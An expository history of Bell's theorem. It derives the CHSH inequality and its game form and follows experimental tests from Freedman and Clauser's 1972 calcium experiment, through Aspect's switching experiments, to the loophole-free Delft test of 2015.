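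Local theories and quantum mechanics differ in how fast the fraction of matching results can grow with the angle θ between the magnets. In a local theory that treats all directions alike, doubling the angle can at most double the fraction. In quantum mechanics the fraction is sin²(θ/2), so doubling a small angle roughly quadruples the fraction.

### Four settings instead of three

Bell's inequality could not yet be tested in a laboratory. Real detectors miss particles, and real analysers sometimes send them out by the wrong exit, so no experiment gives opposite results every time. Clauser and Shimony pointed out that the 1964 argument relies on this perfect anticorrelation in three ways. The algebra uses it, and it justifies the claim that something fixes the results in advance. In the ideal case, every particle that Alice detects also has a partner that Bob detects, so neither of them can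 change which pairs they count by turning a magnet.

In lecture slides, Clauser (2024) goes further: Bell's 1964 paper offered no testable prediction, and given its restrictive assumptions none was possible. That is a little harsh. After the simple proof, Bell gave a more careful one to show that local theories cannot even approximate quantum mechanics. For some directions, their correlations must miss the quantum value by at least about 0.1. Apart from a slight averaging over angles, one step of this proof amounts to

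|P(a, b) − P(a, c)| ≤ 2 + P(b, c) + P(b, b).

Here P(b, b) is the correlation when both magnets point the same way, and experimenters could have measured it instead of assuming it to be −1. But Bell used the line only as a step toward his conclusion about theories and did not present it as a limit on data.

In 1969 Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published the inequality that physicists now call CHSH, after their initials. Alice has two settings, a and a′, and Bob has two, b and b′. The quantity of interest is

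S = P(a, b) + P(a, b′) + P(a′, b) − P(a′, b′).

Suppose that λ fixes all four results, A and A′ for Alice's settings and B and B′ for Bob's, each +1 or −1. For any one pair,

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is zero and the second is +2 or −2. Either way, the whole expression is +2 or −2 for every pair. Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products on a given pair. But if their choice of settings has nothing to do with λ, the pairs measured at each combination of settings are a fair sample of all the pairs, and S is an average of numbers that are each +2 or −2. Therefore

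−2 ≤ S ≤ 2.

This derivation does not require the results to be perfectly correlated at any setting. The line from Bell's careful proof is the special case in which Alice and Bob share one direction.

For the two spins, the best angles are 0° for a, 90° for a′, 45° for b and −45° for b′. Three of the four combinations are then 45° apart, and the fourth, a′ with b′, is 135° apart. Bell's arrow model gives correlations of −0.5 for the first three and +0.5 for the fourth, so S = −2, exactly at the limit. Quantum mechanics gives −0.707 for the first three and +0.707 for the fourth, so S = −2√2, or about −2.83. The minus sign arises only because these particles give opposite results, and it disappears if Bob swaps his labels. Entangled photons of the kind described earlier agree at equal angles, and their correlation is cos 2θ, so the polarisers need only half the angles. Setting them to 0° and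 45° for Alice and 22.5° and −22.5° for Bob gives S = +2.83.

Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum state can give an S above 2√2, or about 2.83. The gap between 2 and 2.83 leaves room for flaws in the apparatus. If they shrink every correlation by the same factor, S still exceeds 2 as long as the correlations keep more than about 71% of their ideal strength. With the three directions from Bell's paper, the threshold would be about 83%.

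### Local theories with chance in them

Clauser and his colleagues still assumed in 1969 that λ fixes every result, so a physicist who believed in irreducible chance could have shrugged the inequality off. Bell removed this assumption in 1971. In its place he put a condition that physicists now call factorizability:

p(A, B | a, b, λ) = p(A | a, λ) × p(B | b, λ).

Given λ and the two settings, the chance of any pair of results is the chance of Alice's result multiplied by the chance of Bob's. The particles may behave randomly, but each must behave independently of the other and of the distant setting.

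Bell illustrated the idea in 1981 with heart attacks in Lille and Lyons. The numbers in the two cities rise and fall together, but nobody supposes that a heart attack in one city causes a heart attack in the other. Hot weather affects both cities, and so do Sundays, when people overeat and quarrel with their families. After accounting for enough of these common factors, we would expect the remaining variation in Lille to be unrelated to that in Lyons. Factorizability applies the same expectation to particles, with λ standing for all the common factors, known or unknown.

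The limit on S follows almost as before. For a given λ, Alice's average results at her two settings are α and α′, and Bob's are β and β′. These averages can now lie anywhere between −1 and +1. Factorizability makes the average of each product equal to the product of the averages, so this λ contributes α(β + β′) + α′(β − β′) to S. The size of this contribution is at most |β + β′| + |β − β′|, which is twice the larger of |β| and |β′|, and so at most 2. S is the average of these contributions over λ, so its size is also at most 2.

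Adding chance to a local theory does not let it explain any more data, because any random process at the detector could have taken place at the source, with its results included in λ. As Wiseman (2014) notes in *The Two Bell's Theorems of John Bell*, the philosopher Arthur Fine pointed out in 1982 that factorizable theories and deterministic local ones can account for exactly the same data. The theorem therefore applies not only to local realism as defined at the start, but also to local theories in which nothing fixes the results beforehand.

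Factorizability combines two conditions. Parameter independence requires that, given λ, the odds at one end do not depend on the setting at the other. Outcome independence requires that, given λ and both settings, learning Alice's result does not change the odds for Bob's. If λ is just the quantum state, quantum mechanics satisfies parameter independence but violates outcome independence. With both magnets at the same angle, Bob has a one-half chance of getting −1, but if Alice is known to have got +1, he is certain to get −1. Bohm's theory satisfies outcome independence, because λ and the settings together fix every result, but it violates parameter independence.

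This distinction underlies a long dispute about what Bell assumed in 1964. Bell insisted in 1981 that determinism was "not assumed but inferred", and complained that nearly every commentator had reported otherwise. Wiseman sides with the commentators. Bell's 1964 locality condition concerns only the distant setting, and ordinary quantum mechanics satisfies it without fixing any results, so the condition does not imply determinism. Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti showed in 1976 that determinism does follow from full factorizability together with perfect correlations. Wiseman seems right about the wording of the 1964 paper, while Bell's account describes a valid argument that Bell could have given. The dispute matters because someone who counts determinism as a separate premise may hope to save locality by dropping it. After 1971, she must also accept that some correlations between distant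 events have no common cause that accounts for them.

### The inequality as a game

*Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) describes the CHSH inequality as a cooperative game between two players, Alice and Bob. A referee sends each of them a question, 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and each replies with 0 or 1. They win if their answers match, except when both questions are 1, when their answers must differ. They can agree on any plan beforehand, but they cannot communicate once the questions arrive, so neither knows what the other was asked.

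If both always answer 0, they win three times out of four, and no plan does better. They win on the first three combinations only if Alice's answer to 0 equals both of Bob's answers and her answer to 1 equals Bob's answer to 0. All four prepared answers are then the same, so the team loses when both questions are 1. If they roll dice, together or separately, they only switch between such plans, so they cannot raise their average above 75%.

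With entangled photons, Alice and Bob can win more often. Alice sets her polariser to 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1, and Bob sets his to 22.5° and −22.5° respectively. Each answers according to the exit their photon takes. Unless both get question 1, the polarisers are 22.5° apart, and the results match with probability cos² 22.5°, or 85.4%. When both get question 1, the polarisers are 67.5° apart, and the results differ with the same probability.

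The game is the CHSH inequality in other words, with questions for settings, answers for outcomes and the shared plan for λ. If the correlation for some combination is P, the answers match with probability (1 + P)/2 and differ with probability (1 − P)/2. Averaging the chance of winning over the four combinations gives

win rate = 1/2 + S/8.

The chance of winning a round is 75% when S = 2 and 85.4% when S = 2.83. Winning every round would require S = 4, which even entanglement does not allow. Over 1,000 rounds, the best team without entanglement would expect 750 wins, give or take about 14, and the best team with it would expect 854, so counting wins would be enough to tell them apart.

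The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Einstein-Bohr debate settled once and for all*, faults both Einstein and Bohr for never asking which verifiable tasks Alice and Bob could perform only with entanglement. He has the benefit of hindsight, but his description of what was missing is fair.

### What the proof assumes

Physicists and philosophers took decades to write out everything that the derivation uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Wiseman give overlapping lists, which together come to the following:

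- Each measurement has exactly one outcome. In many-worlds interpretations of quantum mechanics every possible outcome occurs, so the correlation between "the" two results is not well defined in the way the proof needs.
- Given λ, the setting at one end makes no difference to the odds at the other (parameter independence). This expresses the idea that no influence travels faster than light.
- Correlations between events that do not influence each other have a common cause, and specifying it fully makes the remaining variation independent. Combined with locality, this gives outcome independence.
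- The settings are not correlated with λ (measurement independence).
- Causes come before their effects, and the usual notions of space, time and the speed of light apply to the laboratory.
- Ordinary probability theory applies to λ, so that it makes sense to average over it.

The 1964 version also requires perfect anticorrelation and, on Wiseman's reading, determinism as a separate premise. The CHSH inequality can be derived from factorizability without either premise. An experiment requires auxiliary assumptions about which particles the detectors register and when a measurement counts as finished.

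Measurement independence is easy to overlook because scientists rely on it in almost every experiment. A drug trial would be worthless if the coin tosses that assigned patients to treatment were correlated with how ill they were. Bell's theorem needs the assumption too, because a team that knew all the referee's questions in advance could win every round of the game without entanglement. Bell used it in 1964 and 1971 without stating it, and Clauser and Horne first made it explicit in a footnote in 1974. In 1981 Bell conceded that even if Swiss lottery machines chose the settings, nobody could be certain that the factors that influenced the particles had not also influenced the machines. He thought such a shared influence would be even more mind-boggling than influences faster than light.

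The common-cause requirement is less secure than the Lille and Lyons example suggests. Brown and Timpson (2015), in *Bell on Bell's theorem*, trace how Bell's idea of locality changed. In 1964 he meant to exclude a particular kind of instantaneous action at a distance. From 1976 on he used a broader principle, local causality, which also requires that correlations have local explanations. Brown and Timpson argue that a theory can violate this broader principle without any action at a distance, and offer a version of many-worlds as an example. By 1990 Bell had doubts too, writing that the step from the intuitive idea to its mathematical form should "be viewed with the utmost suspicion", because tidying up an intuition can easily throw out something that mattered. The inequality is a theorem, so any doubt about it must be about whether its premises capture what people meant by locality.

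### What the theorem leaves open

Bell concluded that if extra variables determine the results of measurements without changing the statistical predictions of quantum mechanics, then the setting of one instrument must be able to influence the reading of another, however far away. Many physicists thought he had completed von Neumann's attempt to rule out hidden variables altogether, but the introduction to his 1964 paper cites Bohm's theory as a counterexample. This influence at a distance was the most objectionable feature of Bohm's theory, and Bell had shown that no better-designed theory of the same type could avoid it. He went on to become one of the strongest advocates of Bohm's approach.

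Perfect correlations alone are not mysterious, although popular accounts often present them as evidence of spooky action at a distance. Bell's colleague Reinhold Bertlmann always wore socks of different colours, so anyone who saw a pink sock on one foot knew at once that the other was not pink.

Bell showed in 1964 that local realism and quantum mechanics make different predictions, but nobody yet knew which were right. Quantum mechanics had passed every test so far, but physicists had not tested it on separated particles at the angles where the two sets of predictions differed. Bell thought it conceivable that the quantum predictions held only when experimenters set their instruments early enough for a signal to pass between them at or below the speed of light. He therefore wrote that the crucial experiments would be those in which the settings change while the particles are in flight.

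## Building the first experiments, 1969 to 1982

The experiment that Bell called crucial, in which the settings change while the particles are in flight, did not take place until 1982. In the late 1960s, physicists had not even measured entangled pairs at any angle where local realism and quantum mechanics disagree.

John Clauser, who was finishing a thesis on cosmic microwaves at Columbia, searched published data for a test of local hidden variables and found two candidates. In 1950 Chien-Shiung Wu and Irving Shaknov had measured pairs of gamma rays, and in 1967 Carl Kocher and Eugene Commins at Berkeley had measured pairs of visible photons from calcium atoms. Clauser (1969) pointed out in a physics meeting abstract, *Proposed Experiment to Test Local Hidden-Variable Theories*, that neither experiment was such a test. The gamma-ray correlations could not exceed Bell's limit, and Kocher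 and Commins had used only 0° and 90°, where the rival predictions agree. Clauser proposed repeating the calcium experiment at the angles in between.

Abner Shimony, who taught philosophy and physics at Boston University, had the same plan. "We were scooped," he told his student Michael Horne (Freire 2006, *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*). Shimony called Clauser and suggested that they work together. Richard Holt, a student at Harvard, became the fourth author of the 1969 paper.

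### What the 1969 proposal cost

The new inequality did not require perfect correlations. But Einstein's argument that hidden variables fix every result starts from perfect correlations, so Clauser and his co-authors had to assume that conclusion instead of deriving it. Bell dropped this assumption in his 1971 version.

They chose visible light because good polarisers exist for it, but not for gamma rays. Wu and Shaknov had scattered their gamma rays off electrons, and the direction in which a gamma ray scatters is only a weak guide to its polarisation. Teams that later tried to test Bell's limit with gamma rays used a quantum formula to work out what ideal polarisers would have shown. Clauser and Shimony objected that the formula applies to photons in a quantum state, and a photon with hidden variables presumably isn't in one. The teams were therefore relying on an assumption from one of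 the two theories they wanted to compare.

Detectors, however, missed most visible photons. The atom also recoils as it emits a pair, so the two photons do not leave in exactly opposite directions, and when a lens catches one, the lens opposite often misses the other.

The polarisers in the proposal let one polarisation through and blocked the other, so when a detector registered nothing, nobody could tell whether the polariser had blocked the photon or the detector had missed it. Clauser and his co-authors therefore assumed that once both photons of a pair have passed their polarisers, the chance of detecting both does not depend on the polarisers' angles. Of the choices they made, this one weakened the test most. Nobody could check the assumption directly, because even if an experimenter tested a detector with light of known polarisation, those photons might not have the same hidden variables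 as photons from the entangled pairs.

In the CHSH game, Alice and Bob can win every counted round without entanglement if the referee throws out the rounds in which a player fails to answer. Before each round, they secretly agree on one question that Alice will answer, and she stays silent if she gets the other. Bob then knows her question in every round that counts, so he can always give the winning reply.

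In 1974 Clauser and Horne replaced the assumption with one that many physicists found easier to accept: whatever the value of λ, putting a polariser in front of a detector never makes a count more likely. They also built a local model that violates this assumption and reproduces the quantum predictions exactly, provided the detectors are inefficient enough. Clauser and Shimony justifiably called the model "almost conspiratorial against the experimenter", but it shows that Clauser overstated the case in his 1969 abstract, where he wrote that the experiment must either rule out local hidden variables or disprove quantum theory's predictions. With the detectors of the time, the experiment could rule out local hidden variables only under the extra assumption.

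### Two results that disagreed

Experimenters could count coincidences, which are pairs of clicks a few nanoseconds apart. Let R(φ) be the coincidence rate with the polarisers at an angle φ to each other, R₀ the rate with both polarisers removed, and R₁ and R₂ the rates with only one in place. If the four settings are spaced so that three combinations are φ apart and the fourth is 3φ apart, the limit becomes

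−R₀ ≤ 3R(φ) − R(3φ) − R₁ − R₂ ≤ 0.

Stuart Freedman, a graduate student at Berkeley, simplified this. He put φ = 22.5° into the right-hand limit and φ = 67.5° into the left-hand one. Three times 67.5° is 202.5°, which for a polariser is the same as 22.5°. Subtracting one line from the other removes R₁ and R₂ and leaves

|R(22.5°) − R(67.5°)| / R₀ ≤ 1/4.

With perfect equipment, quantum mechanics predicts 0.354.

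Clauser had moved to Berkeley to work for Charles Townes, a co-inventor of the laser. He wanted to repeat an experiment by Commins, who had told him that "thousands" of experiments already proved the point. Townes persuaded Commins to assign Freedman to the project.

In *Experimental Test of Local Hidden-Variable Theories*, Freedman and Clauser (1972) used an ultraviolet lamp to excite a beam of calcium atoms from a small oven. Some of the atoms reached a state from which they fell back in two steps, giving off a green photon and, typically about 5 nanoseconds later, a violet one. Each polariser was a stack of ten tilted glass sheets on hinged frames, which could fold out of the light's path. The apparatus alternated 100-second counts with the polarisers in and out, to cancel the effect of the slowly fading lamp. Each detector registered fewer than two in every thousand of the photons meant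 for it. Even with the polarisers folded away, the detectors recorded only 0.1 to 0.3 coincidences a second, and the experiment took about 200 hours of counting.

The ratio R/R₀ was 0.400 ± 0.007 at 22.5° and 0.100 ± 0.003 at 67.5°. The difference exceeded the limit of 0.25 by 0.050 ± 0.008, about six standard deviations. Quantum mechanics predicted an excess of 0.051, allowing for the imperfect polarisers and the width of the lenses.

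At Harvard, Holt and his supervisor Francis Pipkin got the opposite result. They excited mercury atoms with an electron beam and used calcite prisms as polarisers. For their apparatus, quantum mechanics predicted a difference of 0.266, barely above the limit set by local realism. After 154.5 hours they had measured 0.216 ± 0.013, which is within that limit and nearly four standard deviations below the quantum prediction.

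Holt and Pipkin looked for errors from stray fields, unwanted isotopes, cosmic rays and other sources. They found that stress in the glass bulb holding the mercury was altering the light's polarisation, but after they corrected for it, their result still disagreed with quantum mechanics. Holt received his doctorate in 1973. He and Pipkin circulated a preprint, and one physicist who read it wrote to Pipkin that the result distressed him because he was due to start teaching quantum mechanics the next semester. They never published the paper.

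In his thesis Holt gave two arguments for disbelieving his own result: Freedman and Clauser had found otherwise, and quantum mechanics had succeeded everywhere else. He saw that the second argument was weak, because a hidden-variable theory might agree with quantum mechanics in every other experiment and differ only in this one.

Clauser and Shimony had a better argument, which did not rely on the theory's reputation. Quantum mechanics predicts strong correlations, and local realism limits how strong they can be. Faults such as stressed glass, misaligned lenses and stray light nearly always weaken a correlation, so they can easily hide a violation of that limit but can hardly create one. They are even less likely to create one of exactly the size quantum mechanics predicts. The argument works for faults that blur the data, but not for detectors that select which pairs are counted, because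 selection can strengthen a correlation, as it does in the game. Clauser and Shimony also noticed a flaw in the Harvard correction. Holt and Pipkin had measured the combined effect of the bulb's two windows on light passing through both, but in the experiment one photon left through each window, so the correction needed the difference between the two effects.

Clauser then repeated the Harvard experiment with a similar mercury source and glass-plate polarisers. At first he got the same anomalous correlation as Holt and Pipkin. He found stress in a badly mounted lens, removed the stress and ran the experiment again. After 412 hours the result agreed with quantum mechanics. Holt told Freire in 2005 that the source of the Harvard error was still unknown.

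Edward Fry and Randall Thompson at Texas A&M University also used mercury, but with a better way of exciting it. An electron beam raised the atoms to a long-lived state, and further along a tunable laser raised a single isotope to the top of the required cascade. There was almost no unwanted light, and they collected their data in 80 minutes. The short run gave the apparatus less time to drift and left them more time to check it.

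| Experiment | Atom | Counting time | Quantum prediction | Measured (local limit 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and Clauser, 1972 | calcium | about 200 hours | 0.301 ± 0.007 | 0.300 ± 0.008 |
| Holt and Pipkin, 1973 | mercury | 154.5 hours | 0.266 | 0.216 ± 0.013 |
| Clauser, 1976 | mercury | 412 hours | 0.284 | 0.289 ± 0.009 |
| Fry and Thompson, 1976 | mercury | 80 minutes | 0.294 ± 0.007 | 0.296 ± 0.014 |

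By 1978 physicists had also done four gamma-ray experiments and one with protons, all of which needed stronger assumptions. One of the gamma-ray experiments, by a group in Catania, disagreed with quantum mechanics. Of the nine experiments done by then, seven agreed with quantum mechanics and two did not.

### The experimenter who hoped for the other answer

Clauser wanted quantum mechanics to fail. He had found its critics more reasonable than its defenders, he thought hidden variables might exist, and as a student during the Vietnam War he "wanted to 'shake the world'". In later lecture slides he wrote that he and his co-authors, unlike Einstein and Bohr, had not automatically assumed that quantum mechanics always gives correct predictions, and added "Heresy!" That description fits Clauser better than Shimony. In April 1969 Shimony wrote to Clauser that he would put the odds at a million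 to one in favour of quantum mechanics. Bell also found it very hard to doubt that the theory would be confirmed, though he allowed a slim chance of a surprise. Fry, like Clauser, was betting against it.

The physicists most confident in quantum theory's predictions had the least reason to test them. Clauser wanted to do the experiment because he hoped, mistakenly, that the predictions would fail. While it was running, he went to see Richard Feynman, who impatiently told him to come back when he had found an error in them. Feynman and Commins were right about the result, but nobody would have known that if everyone had shared their attitude.

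Clauser's hope for a particular result did little harm because in 1969, before anyone took data, he and his co-authors had published the limit to be tested and the angles to be used. That left him little to interpret once the counts were in. When his repeat of the Harvard experiment first gave the answer he had wanted, he kept looking for a fault and found one. The sociologist Bill Harvey argued in 1981 that a scientist's social setting can influence even the content of his results. Freire replies, following Shimony, that Clauser and Holt each got the opposite of what they expected. Two cases prove little about science in general, but they count against the suspicion that these experimenters found what they were looking for.

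### Physics or philosophy?

Few physicists noticed Bell's theorem at first. Freire found only three papers that cited it before Clauser's abstract and the CHSH paper. One was by Bell, and the other two missed the theorem's point. In July 1969 David Bohm and others organised a colloquium in Cambridge on possible alternatives to quantum theory, and none of the participants cited Bell.

Most physicists considered the whole subject philosophy. In his widely used 1958 textbook, Albert Messiah wrote that no further experiment could decide the controversy over quantum mechanics, which now belonged to the philosophy of science. Bell's theorem made this false six years later, but the attitude persisted. When Fry first applied to the National Science Foundation, the reviewers did not dispute his physics. As he remembered it, they objected that the foundation should not waste money on fruitless pursuits.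 He next applied to a private foundation, presenting the Bell test as one of several uses for a general technique, and got the money.

Clauser never got the academic post he wanted. He said that his former supervisor at Columbia warned employers not to hire him to do quantum mechanics experiments, which the supervisor considered "junk science". In 1972 the head of the physics department at San Jose wrote to ask Bernard d'Espagnat whether Clauser's work was real physics. Prejudice was probably not the only cause, since jobs in American physics were scarce in the early 1970s, and several of the people involved later told a historian that the work had not hurt their careers. Holt remembered indifference at Harvard rather than hostility. But Bell took the danger seriously. When Alain Aspect, a young French physicist, brought him a plan for a new test in the mid-1970s, Bell first asked whether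 he had a permanent position.

People interested in the subject set up their own newsletter and meeting. *Hidden Variables and Quantum Uncertainty* (1973) was the first issue of a "written symposium" in *Epistemological Letters*, a newsletter that a Swiss institute mimeographed and posted to anyone who asked. The issue included a postscript by Horne and Shimony under the heading "New experiments: Disagreement with Quantum Mechanics?" The newsletter had no ordinary refereeing, so arguments could go back and forth quickly, and about 60 people wrote for it over 36 issues, including Bell and Shimony. In April 1976 Bell and d'Espagnat gathered 36 participants at Erice in Sicily, where Clauser and Fry presented their new results. Franck Laloë, who was there, recalled that afterwards nobody could seriously think that nature obeyed Bell's limit. Bell was more cautious, and reported that nobody yet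 knew what, if anything, had gone wrong in the Harvard experiment.

Shimony, who had earned a doctorate in philosophy before his doctorate in physics, named this kind of work "experimental metaphysics". The idea, as Cavalcanti (2007) puts it in *Reality, Locality and All That*, is that fundamental philosophical questions "can have, after all, input from experiment". Counting photons can show that a set of premises, some philosophical and some about the apparatus, cannot all be true. Which premise to drop is still a matter for argument, so the experiment alone cannot show that there is no reality independent of observers.

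### Aspect's three experiments

Aspect had a permanent position at a teacher-training college near Paris. He had read Bell's paper in 1974, after three years of teaching in Cameroon, and decided to build the experiment with changing settings. He did two other experiments first, in preparation.

Aspect, Grangier and Roger (1981), in *Experimental Tests of Realistic Local Theories via Bell's Theorem*, used the same calcium cascade as Freedman and Clauser but replaced the lamp with two lasers, which lifted atoms directly to the top of the cascade. Without polarisers, they recorded about 150 true coincidences a second, several hundred times Freedman and Clauser's rate, so 100 seconds of counting at each angle was enough. Their result exceeded Freedman's limit by 0.0572 ± 0.0043, or 13 standard deviations. Quantum mechanics predicted an excess of 0.058.

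They also moved the polarisers as far as 6.5 metres from the source. Schrödinger had suggested in 1935 that entanglement might disappear as two systems separate. Later versions of the idea predicted that this would happen at a distance equal to the length of each photon's wave packet, about 1.5 metres in this experiment. The correlations did not change, even at more than four times that distance.

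The second experiment removed the ambiguity about silent detectors as far as polarisers were concerned. Aspect, Grangier and Roger (1982), in *Experimental Realization of Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen-Bohm Gedankenexperiment*, used glass cubes that transmit one polarisation and reflect the other, with a detector at each exit. Every counted photon now gave a definite +1 or −1, as in Bohm's thought experiment, and nobody had to remove a polariser to work out the correlations. They found

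S = 2.697 ± 0.015,

against a local limit of 2 and a quantum prediction of 2.70 ± 0.05 for their equipment. In the CHSH game this is a win rate of 83.7%, but only over the rounds in which both players answered. The detectors still registered only one or two photons in a thousand. Aspect and colleagues therefore had to assume that the detected pairs were a fair sample of all the pairs. In support, they showed that the total number of coincidences stayed the same when they turned the polarisers. This rules out some kinds of biased selection, but a local model can be arranged to keep the total constant too.

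In all the earlier experiments, the polarisers had stayed at each angle for many seconds. That left time for the kind of signal Bell had worried about in 1964, which would have made the results compatible with local realism. Clauser had written to Bell in February 1969 about rotating the polarisation electronically while the photons were in flight. The usual devices for this accepted only narrow beams and overheated in long runs.

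In *Experimental Test of Bell's Inequalities Using Time-Varying Analyzers*, Aspect, Dalibard and Roger (1982) changed the measurement settings by switching the path of the light. Each photon entered a small tank of water with an ultrasonic wave in it, and the state of the wave determined which of two polarisers, set at different angles, the photon reached. The setting changed about every 10 nanoseconds, while light needed about 40 to cross the 12 metres between the two sides. The switches accepted less light, so the result was less precise than the earlier ones. The version of Bell's inequality they used has an upper limit of 0. They measured 0.101 ± 0.020, five standard deviations above that limit, and quantum mechanics predicted 0.112.

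Physicists noticed this result most. Feynman heard Aspect speak at Caltech in 1984 and wrote afterwards to tell him the talk was excellent.

Aspect's switches were fast enough, but they were not random. Each switch alternated between its two polarisers at a regular frequency near 50 million cycles a second, and the most Aspect could do was run the two at different frequencies so that they did not keep in step. Anyone who had watched one switch for a microsecond could have predicted its setting when the next photon arrived. In principle, an influence travelling no faster than light could have carried the information needed for that prediction to the other side well before the photons set out. To exclude this, each setting would have to depend on something that could not be predicted from the other side.

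## Closing the loopholes: the tests of 2015 and later

In 1998 Gregor Weihs, Anton Zeilinger and colleagues at the University of Innsbruck replaced Aspect's regular switching with random choices. They put two measuring stations 400 metres apart, each with its own random number generator. In each generator, a beam splitter sent photons from a light-emitting diode down one of two paths, and the path a photon took decided the next setting. Light needs 1.3 microseconds to cross 400 metres, and each station took less than a tenth of that to choose a setting and finish a measurement. The stations also kept separate records, each with its own atomic clock, whereas electronic circuits had linked Aspect's two sides. *Tackling Loopholes in Experimental Tests of Bell's Inequality* (Kaiser, 2020) reports that the team measured S = 2.73 ± 0.02.

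A loophole is an assumption about an experiment that, if false, would let local realism survive the result. Weihs and colleagues had closed the locality loophole, the assumption that no signal at or below the speed of light carries information about what is happening on one side to the other. In the CHSH game, such a signal could let Bob hear Alice's question before he answers, and the two could then win every round. But the detectors in the Innsbruck experiment registered only about 5% of the pairs, and Weihs's team admitted that these might not have been a fair sample.

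### Particles that go missing

Players who sometimes stay silent can win every counted round without entanglement. To find how many particles an experimenter can lose before this becomes possible, suppose that each detector registers a fraction η of the particles, independently of the other, and that the experimenter records +1 whenever a detector registers nothing. Every pair then has two outcomes, so the limit of 2 applies without any assumption about the sample.

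In a fraction η² of the pairs both outcomes are real, and these pairs contribute the S that the experimenter would have calculated from complete pairs alone. In a fraction (1 − η)² both outcomes are invented. Their product is always +1, so they contribute 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. When only one outcome is invented, the products average to zero, because the real outcome is +1 or −1 equally often. Under local realism, therefore,

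η²S + 2(1 − η)² ≤ 2, which gives S ≤ 4/η − 2.

When a test counts only the rounds in which both detectors fire, the local-realist limit on the CHSH value S depends on the detector efficiency η. With perfect detectors the limit is 2. It rises to 2.83, the quantum maximum, when η falls to 82.8%, so below that efficiency even ideal maximally entangled pairs cannot contradict local realism. At 66.7% the limit is 4, and a team playing the CHSH game without entanglement could win every counted round.

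In 1993 Philippe Eberhard lowered the threshold from 82.8% to 66.7% by using weakly entangled pairs, which do not give both outcomes equally often. His method needs only one detector on each side, and the outcomes are "click" and "no click". Suppose λ fixes whether each photon of a pair would cause a click at each setting, and take a pair that would give two clicks at a and b. If Bob's photon would give no click at b′, then only Alice would get a click at a and b′. If Alice's photon would give no click at a′, then only Bob would get one at a′ and b. If neither is true, both would get a click at a′ and b′. So

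P(both at a, b) ≤ P(only Alice at a, b′) + P(only Bob at a′, b) + P(both at a′, b′).

The reasoning is the same as for Bell's socks. A lost photon simply counts as "no click", so nobody has to assume that the detected photons are typical. Losses still make a violation harder to see, which becomes clear after adding P(both at a, b′) and P(both at a′, b) to each side:

P(both at a, b) + P(both at a, b′) + P(both at a′, b) − P(both at a′, b′) ≤ P(Alice at a) + P(Bob at b).

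A double click requires both detectors to work, so its probability is multiplied by η², while the probability of a single click is multiplied only by η. At best, the three positive terms on the left and the two terms on the right are all equal before these factors are applied. A violation then requires 3η² to exceed 2η, so η must exceed 2/3. Quantum mechanics comes close to this best case only when the entanglement is very weak.

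Physicists first passed these thresholds with trapped ions instead of photons. In 2001 a group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in Boulder, Colorado, measured S = 2.25 ± 0.03 on pairs of beryllium ions, with detection above 98%. But the ions were only 3 micrometres apart, as Sarubi, Zamora and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection Efficiency Bounds in (Semi-)Device-Independent Scenarios*, so a signal had plenty of time to travel between them. *Bell violation with entangled photons, free of the fair-sampling assumption* (2012) reported the first such test with photons, using superconducting detectors. The measuring stations in that experiment were also too close together to exclude communication.

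### Settings, memory and timing

Physicists call a possible failure of measurement independence the freedom-of-choice loophole. Kaiser reports that a local theory can reproduce the quantum correlations if λ carries, on average, only about 1/22 of a bit of information about the settings, whereas a theory that relies on communication needs at least one bit of communication.

A quantum random number generator cannot by itself rule out a hidden link between the settings and the particles. Its output is unpredictable if quantum mechanics is right, but under local realism hidden variables would govern the generator too. Experimenters can, however, time the choice of settings so that no signal from the particles' emission can reach the generators in time to affect it. Only an earlier event could then have influenced both the particles and the settings.

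A Bell test has many rounds, so particles or detectors might respond to the settings and outcomes of earlier pairs. Such memory would require no influence faster than light, but it would invalidate the usual error bars, which treat the rounds as independent.

Experimenters also have to decide which clicks belong to the same pair, and they usually accept clicks that fall within a few nanoseconds of each other. If a particle's delay depends on the setting it meets, some pairs will miss the window, and these could be just the pairs that would have lowered S. Experimenters can avoid this problem by fixing the time slots in advance, for instance with a pulsed laser, so that they can identify each trial without comparing clicks from the two sides. *Bell violation with entangled photons, free of the coincidence-time loophole* (2013) derived inequalities that avoid the problem even when applied to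 data already taken.

### Why one experiment had to close them all

By 2013 physicists had closed the locality loophole in some experiments and the detection loophole in others. Local realism was still compatible with all the results, because the photons detected at Innsbruck might have been a biased sample and the Boulder ions might have exchanged signals. Bell's limit applies only when every assumption holds in the same experiment, so closing the loopholes in separate experiments was not enough.

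A theory that escaped in this way would need one mechanism for photons and another for ions, and both would have to imitate quantum mechanics. Few physicists expected to find such a theory. Cryptographers had a more practical worry, because some encryption schemes use a Bell test to check that a device is secure, and a dishonest manufacturer could combine any number of tricks to pass the test. Larsson (2014), in *Loopholes in Bell Inequality Tests of Local Realism*, still called closing all the loopholes together "an open task".

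The loopholes were hard to close in the same experiment because the remedies conflict. Long distances leave time to choose measurements at random, but photons get lost on the way. Trapped ions almost always give a result, but they are close together and slow to read.

### The Delft test

Ronald Hanson's group at Delft University of Technology avoided this conflict by measuring particles that stayed in place. In *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015) used two electrons in separate diamond chips, housed in laboratories 1,280 metres apart. Each electron was at a defect where a nitrogen atom sits next to a gap in the crystal.

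To entangle the electrons, the group made each one emit a photon whose time of emission, early or late, was entangled with the electron's spin. The photons travelled through optical fibre to a third laboratory, roughly midway, and met at a beam splitter. Sometimes the detectors there registered one early and one late photon at different exits. Since nothing showed which electron had emitted which photon, this detection left the two electrons entangled, although they had never been near each other. This happened about six times in every billion attempts, or roughly one usable pair an hour.

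The detection in the middle signaled that a pair was ready, and Bell himself had suggested a signal of this kind. In earlier experiments, a lost photon meant a missing result, but in this "event-ready" scheme it only meant that a trial had not started. In every trial that did start, both electrons gave an outcome. The experimenters shone a laser on each defect, which lit up if the spin was in one state and stayed dark if it was in the other. They recorded any light as +1 and darkness as −1, so they had a result even when they detected no light. They read the spins correctly about 97% of the time at one station and 96% at the other.

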